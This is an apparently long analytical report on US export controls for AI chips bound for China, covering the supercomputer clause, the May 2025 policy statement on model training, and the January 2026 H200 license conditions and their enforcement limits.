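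The company could also build the same cluster in stages. If it first bought 4,000 H20s, it would have 176 petaflops, too little to count as a supercomputer. If a second dealer later sold it 600 more, the total would rise to about 202 petaflops, enough to count as one. The first seller would have done nothing wrong, because it had no knowledge of a supercomputer when it shipped. The second might think it was supplying a cluster of only 600 chips, since only the buyer would know the total. The buyer may itself need a license for the original 4,000 once they become part of a supercomputer, because the change of end use could count as a transfer.

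A commenter raised this problem in general terms, calling the threshold a "moving target." The commenter said an operator could quietly upgrade its computer with parts from other suppliers, making the buyer's earlier signed statement untrue. Sellers might therefore have to ask for a new statement with every sale to every computer installation in China. The commenter suggested that BIS publish a list of the supercomputers it had in mind.

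BIS replied that it would keep adding organizations involved with supercomputers to the Entity List. It encouraged sellers to obtain statements about end use, but said it did not expect them from every computer user in China. The 2023 rule also added a red flag for customers that have said they intend to develop or produce supercomputers in China. Even with this red flag, the second dealer in the example would have no reason to ask about the other 4,000 chips unless the buyer or the press had mentioned them.

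BIS's published answers to questions gave sellers limited help. According to the National Law Review, the first set, dated October 28, 2022, covered Hong Kong and Macau, chip factories, the release of technology to foreign nationals, American workers, licenses and encryption. A later answer said BIS expected Americans whose work might support Chinese chip factories to check public information, the capability of the items, market data and end-use statements. In 2023 BIS confirmed that the same standard applies to section 744.23. These sources could reveal a large, publicized project, but a seller has no right to count the chips in a customer's building.

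The definition is also hard to apply to commercial clouds. A Chinese provider might have 5,000 H20s in one hall and rent them out a few at a time to hundreds of customers. Their combined speed is above the limit, but it is unclear whether they form one computing "system." The hall will almost certainly have Ethernet, which BIS named as an example of a suitable connection. BIS also said that the second note, which mentions "closely coupled" cores, describes a typical supercomputer and adds no requirement to the main definition. On that reading, many large commercial data centers would qualify as supercomputers. On a narrower reading, the servers would become a supercomputer only when the provider had them work together on one job, perhaps for only a week.

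BIS was evidently unsure about the result. In the 2023 rule it asked the public whether its definition might increasingly cover commercial data centers, and what criteria would cover supercomputers that support foreign governments but exclude data centers "strictly involved in the commercial sector." Such criteria would make the rule more precise, but sellers would have to find out who uses a machine and for what, which the present definition does not require. For a cloud with hundreds of customers, the answer could change every day. A seller can tell from a cloud provider's order whether it includes equipment for linking thousands of chips closely, but not which customers will use the chips.

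The clause covers supercomputers that are in China or headed there, including one that a Chinese company assembles in Malaysia and then ships to China. It does not cover a Chinese company's supercomputer that stays in Malaysia or Norway. In 2023 BIS closed part of this gap by adding to section 744.23 an end-user control on advanced chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data center abroad. The control covers advanced chips even in small quantities, but it does not cover the ordinary processors that the supercomputer clause would catch inside China.

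The machine abroad is the easiest of these cases for a seller to judge, because the seller can investigate the delivery address and the buyer's ownership before shipping. But a Chinese company can also rent a foreign machine. A commenter warned BIS that Chinese users could move their work to supercomputers in other countries, or even in the United States. The commenter added that BIS had restricted what Americans could do to help Chinese chip factories but had no matching restriction for supercomputing. BIS said it shared the concern about rented computing and was considering a response.

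### Foreign-made parts and the 28 organizations

Many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology come from factories outside the United States. If BIS controlled only shipments from America, a Chinese builder could order from those factories instead. The 2022 rule therefore used foreign direct product rules to extend the EAR to certain foreign-made items.

One of these rules matches the supercomputer clause. It applies to an item made abroad if the item is a direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is a product of such technology. This holds only if the maker or seller knows that the item is for a supercomputer in China or for one of its parts. A Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment to make a processor may therefore need an American license to send it to a supercomputer builder in Wuxi,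 even though neither company is American.

A second rule depends on who the customer is. BIS applied it to 28 Chinese organizations that were already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology, several other universities, the server maker Sugon, the processor designer Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. Supplying these organizations with anything subject to the EAR already required a license, and the rule made many more foreign-made goods subject to the EAR.

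Here the foreign seller needs a license if it knows that one of the 28 is a party to the sale, for example as the buyer or end user, or that its product will go into something that one of them makes, buys or orders, even if it knows of no supercomputer. A foreign factory that makes chips for Phytium therefore does not have to find out whether they will end up in a weapons laboratory or an office computer. BIS presumes that it will deny licenses for most of the 28. For five AI companies, it reviews a few kinds of goods case by case, including items needed to detect or treat infectious diseases.

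It is also sometimes unclear how the listed-organization rule applies. A commenter described a company that buys equipment made by one of the 28 listed organizations and adds a foreign-made part to it for an unlisted customer. BIS said the part still needs a license because adding it continues the listed organization's production. Others asked about a listed organization that only owns shares in one of the companies involved. BIS replied that the answer would depend on the facts.

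Foreign manufacturers also complained about the burden of checking several such rules at once, and one commenter predicted that some would break them through ignorance. BIS accepted that the burden had grown. It said that each rule is a series of questions, and that the rule doesn't apply if the answer to any required question is "no". It also offered a model certificate that companies in a supply chain can use to tell one another that an item may be subject to the EAR. A seller can answer the main question for the 28 organizations by checking names, but under the supercomputer rule a chip factory several steps away from the finished machine must rely on what its customers say.

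### Later changes and the H20

The 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17, 2023, extended the supercomputer clause beyond China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5, which includes Russia and Iran. BIS amended section 744.23 again in April 2024, with a rule of corrections and clarifications, and in two later rules. None of these three rules changed the destinations for supercomputers, which were the same in the February 2025 text.

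BIS later softened its review of license applications. Under the 2022 regulation, it presumed denial for every supercomputer application. The regulation's introduction mentioned an exception for users with headquarters in the United States or partner countries, but the legal text gave that exception only to chip factories. By February 2025, BIS presumed approval for most users with headquarters in those countries. An American company with a large data center in Shanghai would still need a license for the center's parts, but could expect to get one. BIS had also begun to review applications case by case if a foreign product that needs no license could do the same job. In January 2026, it again changed its review of some advanced chips for China.

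In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. About 4,550 H20s were enough to reach the threshold in the clause's definition of a supercomputer, a small purchase for a large internet company. Nvidia no longer had to judge which customers would exceed that number, because every H20 sold to China now needed a license.

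## The May 2025 statement on training AI models for Chinese companies

The new license requirement for the H20 did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad to train their models. The Biden administration had tried to stop this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a license to export advanced chips worldwide and to export the numbers that make up some advanced models. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a National Law Review article by a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, explains that the rule also presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an illegal export of such a model. In effect, providers could not have offered those services to Chinese customers.

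On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS published three documents the same day. One warned companies against using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. Another advised sellers on how to keep American chips from being diverted. The third, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains in two pages when helping to train an AI model for a Chinese company may require a license. BIS called it an update to its earlier advisory opinions without naming them, but it probably meant the ones on cloud computing.

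The statement matters mainly when the chip buyer is not Chinese, because the 2023 end-user control already covers Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether the 2023 control still applied. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

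### Three ways to help train a model

BIS named three activities that may require a license:

- supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for parties with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud provider or another company already has, knowing that they will now train models for such parties;
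- as a US person, providing any support or service, knowing that it will be used for such training or "may assist" it.

The Texas company from the earlier example would be supplying chips if it sold 2,000 H200s to the Norwegian cloud provider. If the provider used them for Norwegian banks and then began using them to train models for the developer in Beijing, that would be a change of use. BIS's wording fits this second case awkwardly because it refers to training "by the transferee," and a provider that keeps its chips and only changes what they are used for has not transferred them to anyone in the ordinary sense. BIS probably meant to include this case, because the same sentence repeats the definition of a transfer as a change in end use or end user.

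A US person's support can require a license even if no chip moves. An American cloud company could need one for work it does in its own data center in Virginia, and so could an American engineer employed by the Norwegian provider. This part of the statement is based on section 744.6, which BIS kept as an exception for certain weapons in its 2009 cloud opinion. The section now also covers some support for military intelligence.

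BIS defined training as "feeding large quantities of data into the model" while optimization algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. It set no minimum for the amount of data, the number of chips or the size of the model.

### Knowledge of the customer and of the model's purpose

None of these activities requires a license merely because the customer is Chinese. BIS introduces all three with a sentence that limits them to cases where there is "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account, in which a company must know both that the chips or services will help train a model for a party based in one of these countries and that the model will have one of these purposes.

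| Condition | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The chips are advanced AI chips or servers containing them (not needed for a US person's support) | Model numbers and data sheets |
| Someone supplies them, changes their use or provides support | Shipping records, contracts, staff records |
| The work is training | The customer's order, software and job records |
| The training is for a party based in a D:5 country or Macau | Company registers, payments, who receives the finished model |
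| The model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | A contract with a weapons laboratory or intelligence unit, military funding, specialized training data |
| The company knew both whom the training was for and what the model was for | Emails, answers to its questions, red flags it ignored |

A seller can establish the first two conditions from its own records and can often find out where a customer has its headquarters. It usually has to ask the cloud provider whether the work is training. The model's purpose is even harder to establish, because it may depend on what the provider's customer does after training.

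The condition about purpose is easy to miss. A May 2025 alert from Crowell & Moring leaves it out of the opening summary and includes it only in the detailed account. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*, published on Mondaq, does the same. BIS encouraged the mistake in the last paragraph of its statement, which gives "training of AI models" for parties based in these countries as an example of an activity that may trigger a license requirement, without repeating the condition.

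The statement covers any party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, not only companies on the Entity List. BIS's chip rules mention ultimate parents, but the statement does not, so it is less clear whether it applies when a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary orders the training. Hughes Hubbard read "for or on behalf of" to include indirect arrangements, which would cover a subsidiary that passes the model to its parent.

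Military intelligence is also narrower than military use. A model that schedules repairs for army trucks serves the military but not necessarily its intelligence services. A separate clause, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers broader military use in China, but only for products on a special list. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, proposed in July 2024, would extend the limits on US persons' support to a wider group of military and intelligence users. The May 2025 statement covered only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

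### From a shopping chatbot to an army's model

If the Norwegian provider trains a customer-service chatbot for a Chinese shopping company, the work is training and the customer is Chinese, but nothing suggests a weapons or intelligence purpose. The provider needs no license under the statement. It would still be sensible to keep a record of what the customer ordered and why the explanation was believable. (Since November 2026, a separate rule has required a license above a certain amount of computing power, whatever the model is for.)

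A Chinese university with defense ties is harder to judge. The ties are a reason to ask questions, but the university may want to train a model for a civilian purpose, such as predicting floods. A grant from an intelligence agency or training images of labeled foreign warships would point to a forbidden purpose. Without such evidence, the provider has a suspicion about the customer but no particular knowledge of the model. If the customer were itself a military intelligence organization, its identity could be enough because BIS wrote "end use/user," much as Arzamas-16's identity was enough in the IBM case.

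Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular task. It fits BIS's definition of training in that an algorithm evaluates the outputs and improves the model. But the definition also requires "large quantities" of data, and fine-tuning may use little. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool for processing military intelligence from Llama 2, a model the American company Meta published for anyone to download. They fine-tuned the version with 13 billion adjustable numbers on about 100,000 military dialogues.

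That job needs very little equipment. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory for each number in the model:

13 billion × 16 bytes = 208 gigabytes

A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who saw the dialogues would recognize the military purpose, but no chip seller would notice an order for one server. Sellers do notice large orders, but these are more often for training general models, whose purpose is much less clear.

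If the provider only runs a finished model, none of the three activities covers the work directly, because all of them concern training. In its public announcement, BIS warned more broadly about using American chips for both "training and inference" of Chinese models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS's military-intelligence regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is intended, even partly, for military-intelligence use in China. The regulation doesn't mention training, so a seller who knows that its chips will run a finished model for a Chinese intelligence unit cannot avoid the requirement just because the May statement doesn't mention inference. Inference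 can also help with training, for example when one model writes practice questions for another. A US person who knowingly provided that service might be assisting the training.

The most difficult case is a general-purpose model that the army adopts later. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models for anyone to download. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defense industry. Reuters could not verify the procurement figure. A mention in these records also does not establish an intelligence use, because the army might want a chatbot for a hospital, for example.

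If an intelligence unit later adopted the model, that would not show that the cloud provider knew of this purpose when it trained the model. But if the same developer came back to train the next version, the provider would have reason to expect the same users and would have to decide whether that expectation amounted to a "high probability."

BIS did not explain how to make this decision. The regulation's test is whether an item is "intended, entirely or in part" for military intelligence, while the statement's test is whether the model "will be used" for it. Under the statement's wording, a license might be necessary for almost any strong model that a Chinese developer plans to publish, because an intelligence unit is likely to try it at some point. That reading makes the condition about purpose almost meaningless. The regulation's wording is better suited to a model trained for an intelligence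 unit. A general model would then rarely qualify, however useful the unit later found it, so a developer could avoid the condition by building a general model first.

### The force of a statement that is not a regulation

A policy statement cannot add a license requirement to the EAR. BIS would still have to show that a company broke a regulation, such as the clause on military intelligence, before penalizing it. The statement can make this easier because the company can no longer claim that it saw no reason to ask questions. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) goes further and argues that the May documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters, so they may need licenses for sales that previously needed none.

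That seems too strong if it means knowledge about a particular model. BIS wrote that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses. Potential is less than a high probability, and a general warning about training for Chinese companies is little evidence about one shopping chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* is more moderate. It treats training for a Chinese customer as a red flag that the seller must investigate, and whether the seller knew of a forbidden purpose as a separate, later question. But the firm adds that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

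Other lawyers disagreed about whether BIS had changed anything. The National Law Review article argued that BIS had only repeated existing controls, and that without the Diffusion Rule no export control would restrict cloud computing as such. Companies could therefore, it argued, use lawfully obtained chips for any purpose, including AI development for China. As evidence, it cited BIS's 2023 statement that the agency was still considering how to respond to Chinese use of rented computing. The argument is sound for ordinary commercial training, but "any purpose" goes too far because the restrictions on weapons and military intelligence remained in force.

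Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from BIS Announcements and Guidance* took nearly the opposite view, saying that BIS had "quietly" expanded its controls and might now attribute knowledge to cloud providers with Chinese customers. Hughes Hubbard wrote that the access BIS described "would trigger" the restrictions and expected BIS to bring cases based on high probability instead of proof of actual knowledge.

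The claim that BIS expanded the rule has some merit. The regulation concerns what a chip is intended for, and the Norwegian provider's chips are intended for training. BIS also considers how someone will use the trained model. That is a reasonable reading of the clause, but the clause doesn't explicitly include this later use, and a company could contest the reading if the chips never left Norway and the provider had no part in how the model was used.

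The Entity List may be a greater danger to a foreign cloud provider than a fine. BIS warned that it could list foreign parties that train models which "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese companies, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs." BIS would not have to show that the provider knew the model's purpose, or that anyone had used the model that way. A listed provider would need a license for American chips and for parts to maintain those it already had. Crowell & Moring compared such listings to a "secondary sanction," a penalty on foreigners for dealings that US law does not forbid.

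This gives the provider a reason to be more cautious than the license rule requires. Almost any capable general model could help an intelligence analyst summarize documents, so even the shopping company's chatbot might fall within "could support." BIS is unlikely to list a company over such a chatbot, but without a definition of the phrase, the provider can't be certain.

### What the recommended checks reveal

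The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists the 11 red flags for chip sales and seven checks. Nine of the red flags concern who the buyer is, where it is or how it has bought chips before. These include a home address for an order too large for personal use, a website whose English and Chinese versions differ suspiciously, and premises shared with a company on a US restricted list. The other two are a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not based in China.

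Some of these red flags will appear in many innocent sales. BIS lists one for customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received many more afterward. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a worldwide rush for AI chips, so most honest buyers of large quantities probably fit this red flag. The one about Chinese users is also broad, since a cloud provider may have Chinese customers who only want to host a website.

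None of the 11 red flags is about what the chips compute, and only two of the seven checks are about how they will be used. BIS recommended the checks for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of partner countries that includes Norway.

| Recommended check | What the seller can learn |
|---|---|
| When the customer was founded | Identity |
| Who owns the customer, up to the ultimate parent | Identity |
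| Who will use the chips and for what, for example whether the order suits the customer's business | Identity, and a rough idea of use |
| Tell the customer that US rules apply to the chips | Nothing directly, but the customer cannot later plead ignorance |
| Get a signed certification of the user and intended use | The use that the customer declares |
| Get a written attestation from the data center | Whether the user may operate there, and capacity |
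| Find out whether the data center can run over 10 megawatts of advanced servers | Capacity |

BIS also suggested visiting the data center or hiring an independent auditor. Either step would expose a fake data center, which is useful against smuggling. But like the visits GAO reviewed, these checks would rarely show what the machines compute, and the recommended data-center attestation does not cover which jobs run there.

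The 10-megawatt threshold is a measure of size. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H200 server at about 10.2 kilowatts at full load:

10,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8 = about 7,800 chips

The figure would be somewhat lower after allowing for network and storage equipment. BIS said that data centers of this size or larger deserve more scrutiny because they could provide many chips for training. The same chips could equally be used to answer search engine queries. A smaller center can also train a strong model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At the same power per server, those chips would need about 2.6 megawatts.

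The certification most directly addresses how the chips will be used. The customer states what it intends to do with them and promises not to export or transfer them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS suggested also asking whether the customer will use the chips itself, resell them or rent them out, where it will install them, and where the end user has its headquarters. A false answer could help investigators later, and BIS says a refusal to answer may be a red flag. But a cloud provider can unknowingly give a wrong answer if its own customer has lied about the model.

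BIS suggested that cloud providers also attest that they are not giving anyone access to advanced chips to train AI models on behalf of parties based in D:5 countries or Macau. This attestation has no exception for civilian models, so the Norwegian provider could not truthfully sign it while training the shopping company's chatbot, even though the policy statement would not require a license for that work.

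According to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, skipping the recommended checks does not itself violate the EAR, but BIS could treat it as willful avoidance of the facts and therefore as a "reason to know" of a violation. Skipping them could also increase the penalty. A cautious seller may therefore demand the broad attestation from every cloud provider and turn away those that cannot sign. That would stop some lawful training, and the seller would still be relying on the provider's word about what its customers compute.

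## The January 2026 license conditions for selling the H200 to China

The May 2025 statement mattered mainly for chips outside China. For sales to China, BIS presumed that it would deny a license for any chip as powerful as the H200, so a buyer's promises about use made little difference. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and AMD could sell the similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent payment to the US government.

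BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews applications to sell the H200 to China case by case if the seller supplies a long list of certifications, including some about what the chips will be used for and who will use them. The old safeguard plans contained similar promises, but they usually covered one machine in one guarded building. The buyers are now companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which rent computing power to many customers.

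### Which chips and sales qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the memory that holds the data a chip is working on, and bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can read and write it. Bandwidth matters especially for inference, because a chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece of text it produces. A model of 70 billion numbers, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes per second:

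4,800 ÷ 70 = about 69

One H200 can therefore read the whole model about 69 times a second, which limits a single user to roughly 69 short pieces of text per second.

The H200 is well within both limits. The MI325X barely fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS evidently chose the limits with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

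The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. On arrival they incur a 25 percent tariff, which in practice is how the government collects its share. Chips for nearly every use within the United States are exempt from the tariff.

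BIS still applies a presumption of denial to sales to Chinese-owned data centers outside China. Alibaba could therefore get a license for H200s in Hangzhou but would probably be refused one for the same chips in Malaysia, even though US officials have generally had less freedom to inspect sites in China. BIS gave no reason for treating the two locations differently.

BIS also made a matching change to section 744.23, which contains the supercomputer clause. The change covers advanced chips such as the H200, but not the ordinary processors and parts in the supercomputer clause, which still need a separate license. Exporters could easily need one, since about 1,500 H200s are enough for a supercomputer, and by May 2026 BIS had approved 50 times as many for each of several companies.

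### Who vouches for what

The certifications are in paragraph (dd) of a supplement to part 748 of the EAR, which covers license applications. An application that includes neither the certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export is reviewed under the presumption of denial.

| Subject | What the seller must certify or supply | Where the facts come from | What could check them |
|---|---|---|---|
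| Chip | Speed, memory, connections and power; a laboratory test before export | Seller and laboratory | A second test |
| Quantity | Exports to China stay within half of US sales of the chip | Seller | Sales and shipping records |
| Quantity | No delays for US customers and no factory capacity taken from them | Seller and chip factory | Order books, factory schedules |
| Buyer | Physical security and Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures | Buyer | Documents, a site visit |
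| Use | No weapons or military use, and no remote access for forbidden users | Buyer and its customers | Customer records, programs, data |
| Use | A list of certain remote users | Buyer | The buyer's customer records |
| Use | Limits on sharing models trained on the chips | Buyer and its customers | File transfers, account records |

The seller makes all of these certifications to BIS, even when only the buyer knows the facts. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) concludes that the rule effectively makes Chinese buyers adopt a compliance system that satisfies the US government. But the buyer sends its evidence through the seller, which wants the sale to go ahead.

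BIS wrote that it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications using whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can check the quantities by asking for records in the United States. The cap limits the total TPP sent to China to half the total shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips, so if Nvidia had sold two million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to one million to China. But most of the evidence on whether the conditions on use are being met is in Chinese data centers.

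### The four conditions on use

**No prohibited use.** The seller confirms that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for military or military-intelligence purposes. It also confirms that no military user and no organization on the Entity List will have remote access. This condition is broader than the May 2025 statement, which left out ordinary military uses. Using the chips for a model that schedules army truck repairs would probably break it.

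The wording is also stricter than a normal end-use clause because it is not limited to what the seller knows. If a customer lies, the seller may give BIS a false statement in good faith. It is unclear whether BIS would penalize an honest mistake. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of "certification risk" and expects licenses for exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply."

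The seller must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are meant to keep out forbidden users, and pass it to BIS. An official can judge from the description whether the procedures look sensible, but would need to see the results for actual customers to learn whether the buyer follows them.

The seller must list the intended remote users, meaning cloud customers, that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or that have a headquarters or ultimate parent there. For a Chinese cloud provider, this could mean nearly all its customers. BIS can compare the names with the Entity List, but the seller does not have to state what each customer will compute. Paragraph (dd) also sets no schedule for updating the list of users, although a cloud provider may gain customers every day.

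**Limits on rented training and inference.** In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that the receiving facility must "manage and limit" cloud services, including training and inference, to prevent unauthorized access. The regulation itself does not contain this phrase and has narrower terms for cloud providers, which must keep out forbidden users. Unless BIS agrees, they must not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips to an end user that the license application did not disclose. They must also not give a forbidden user remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

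These conditions do not restrict training or inference as such, so a Chinese provider can train the largest model its chips allow, for itself or for a permitted customer.

Read literally, the condition on weights requires BIS's permission to publish the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, because publication would pass them to people who had not been disclosed to BIS. This could affect Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and also publishes models for anyone to download. BIS did not discuss published models and may have meant only private transfers. Outsiders could easily see that a model had been published, but BIS would still have to show that the company trained it on licensed H200s and not on its other chips.

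The condition on remote access is even harder to enforce. If a company uses its H200s to train a chatbot for the public, an army officer can open an account. To comply fully, the company would have to know each user's identity and employer.

### If a promise is false

Suppose a Chinese cloud provider plans to rent 500 H200s to a software company in Shenzhen. The company says it will train a model to forecast shipping traffic, but a naval institute is paying for the work and will receive the model. The provider adds the company to its list, screens it, and finds an ordinary business. The seller forwards the provider's findings to BIS, which finds no match on the Entity List and approves the license.

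Three conditions are now unmet, although the provider and the seller both believed what they certified. An American visitor who counted the chips would find all 500 in place. The evidence would be in the institute's payments, the training data and the record of who received the finished model.

If BIS learned the truth, it could refuse the provider's next application or add the software company to the Entity List. It could also bring a case against anyone who had knowingly made a false statement, though this would have little effect on people who stayed in China. When IBM's computers reached a Russian weapons laboratory, Russia could later move the machines to a civilian center. But BIS could not undo the training, because a trained model is a file and the institute could keep a copy after the chips had gone back to legitimate work.

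### What the laboratory measures

BIS requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the seller or buyer. It may test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. It checks that TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application.

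The laboratory test is useful if BIS fears that a seller might ship a stronger chip under the H200's name. It does not show how the buyer will use the chip, because the laboratory finishes before the buyer loads any software. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, but that power also protects only the accuracy of the measurements.

### Approvals without deliveries

BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more license applications a year. Pillsbury thought companies might struggle to meet the conditions. It noted that John Molenaar, chair of the House committee on China, had warned that a worldwide memory shortage could make it hard to certify supply.

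The conditions did not prove prohibitive. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since it may have reduced some quantities or still been reviewing them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest approvals, counting subsidiaries with their parents:

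| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |

The records, dated May 11, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped." Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS approved their licenses. That list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so an exporter could supply a listed company and still certify that the company was not a military end user. But the listing would be a strong reason to ask what the chips were for.

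It is also uncertain how closely officials examined the applications. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two people told The Information that he had sometimes ordered approval over other departments' objections.

For months the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. In February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. In May Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. In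 July Kessler still described "minimal exports."

By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, although the US had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could ship chips to Hong Kong. By November about 600,000 chips were in storage there, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

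That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the stock as Chinese sales that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

China also set its own condition on use. According to AsiaOne, citing The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The American rule does not distinguish between training and inference. Beijing is better placed than Washington to enforce such a distinction because it can question the companies and inspect their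 data centers.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The dispute over conditional sales

Critics objected before the rule took effect. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing on January 14 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). BIS's view in 2023 was that purely civil sales to China had become much harder to identify. This strengthens the critics' case, since a buyer's certification does little to help identify such sales.

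Defenders of conditional sales can reply that the buyers are large, well-known companies that want more chips and would lose access if BIS caught them cheating. Without licensed sales, Chinese buyers turn to middlemen, who certify nothing. In late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, so losing licensed access would hurt these companies. But the threat of losing access deters cheating only if BIS is likely to discover a breach, and it is weaker when Beijing may block the next shipment anyway.

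The administration's case depends less on supervising how the chips are used. BIS wrote that the conditions keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and protect the supply for American customers. The H200 is also a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial argument in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

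The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, responds that the H200 is far better than any Chinese chip and six times as powerful as the other American chips that China may buy. Beijing's conduct also weakens the commercial argument. Beijing allows H200s mainly for training and reserves inference for Chinese chips, so China can use American hardware where it most needs it without giving up the rest of its market.

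In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed such chips. More people could then examine an application, but they would have to rely on the same certifications. After the committee released the license records in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

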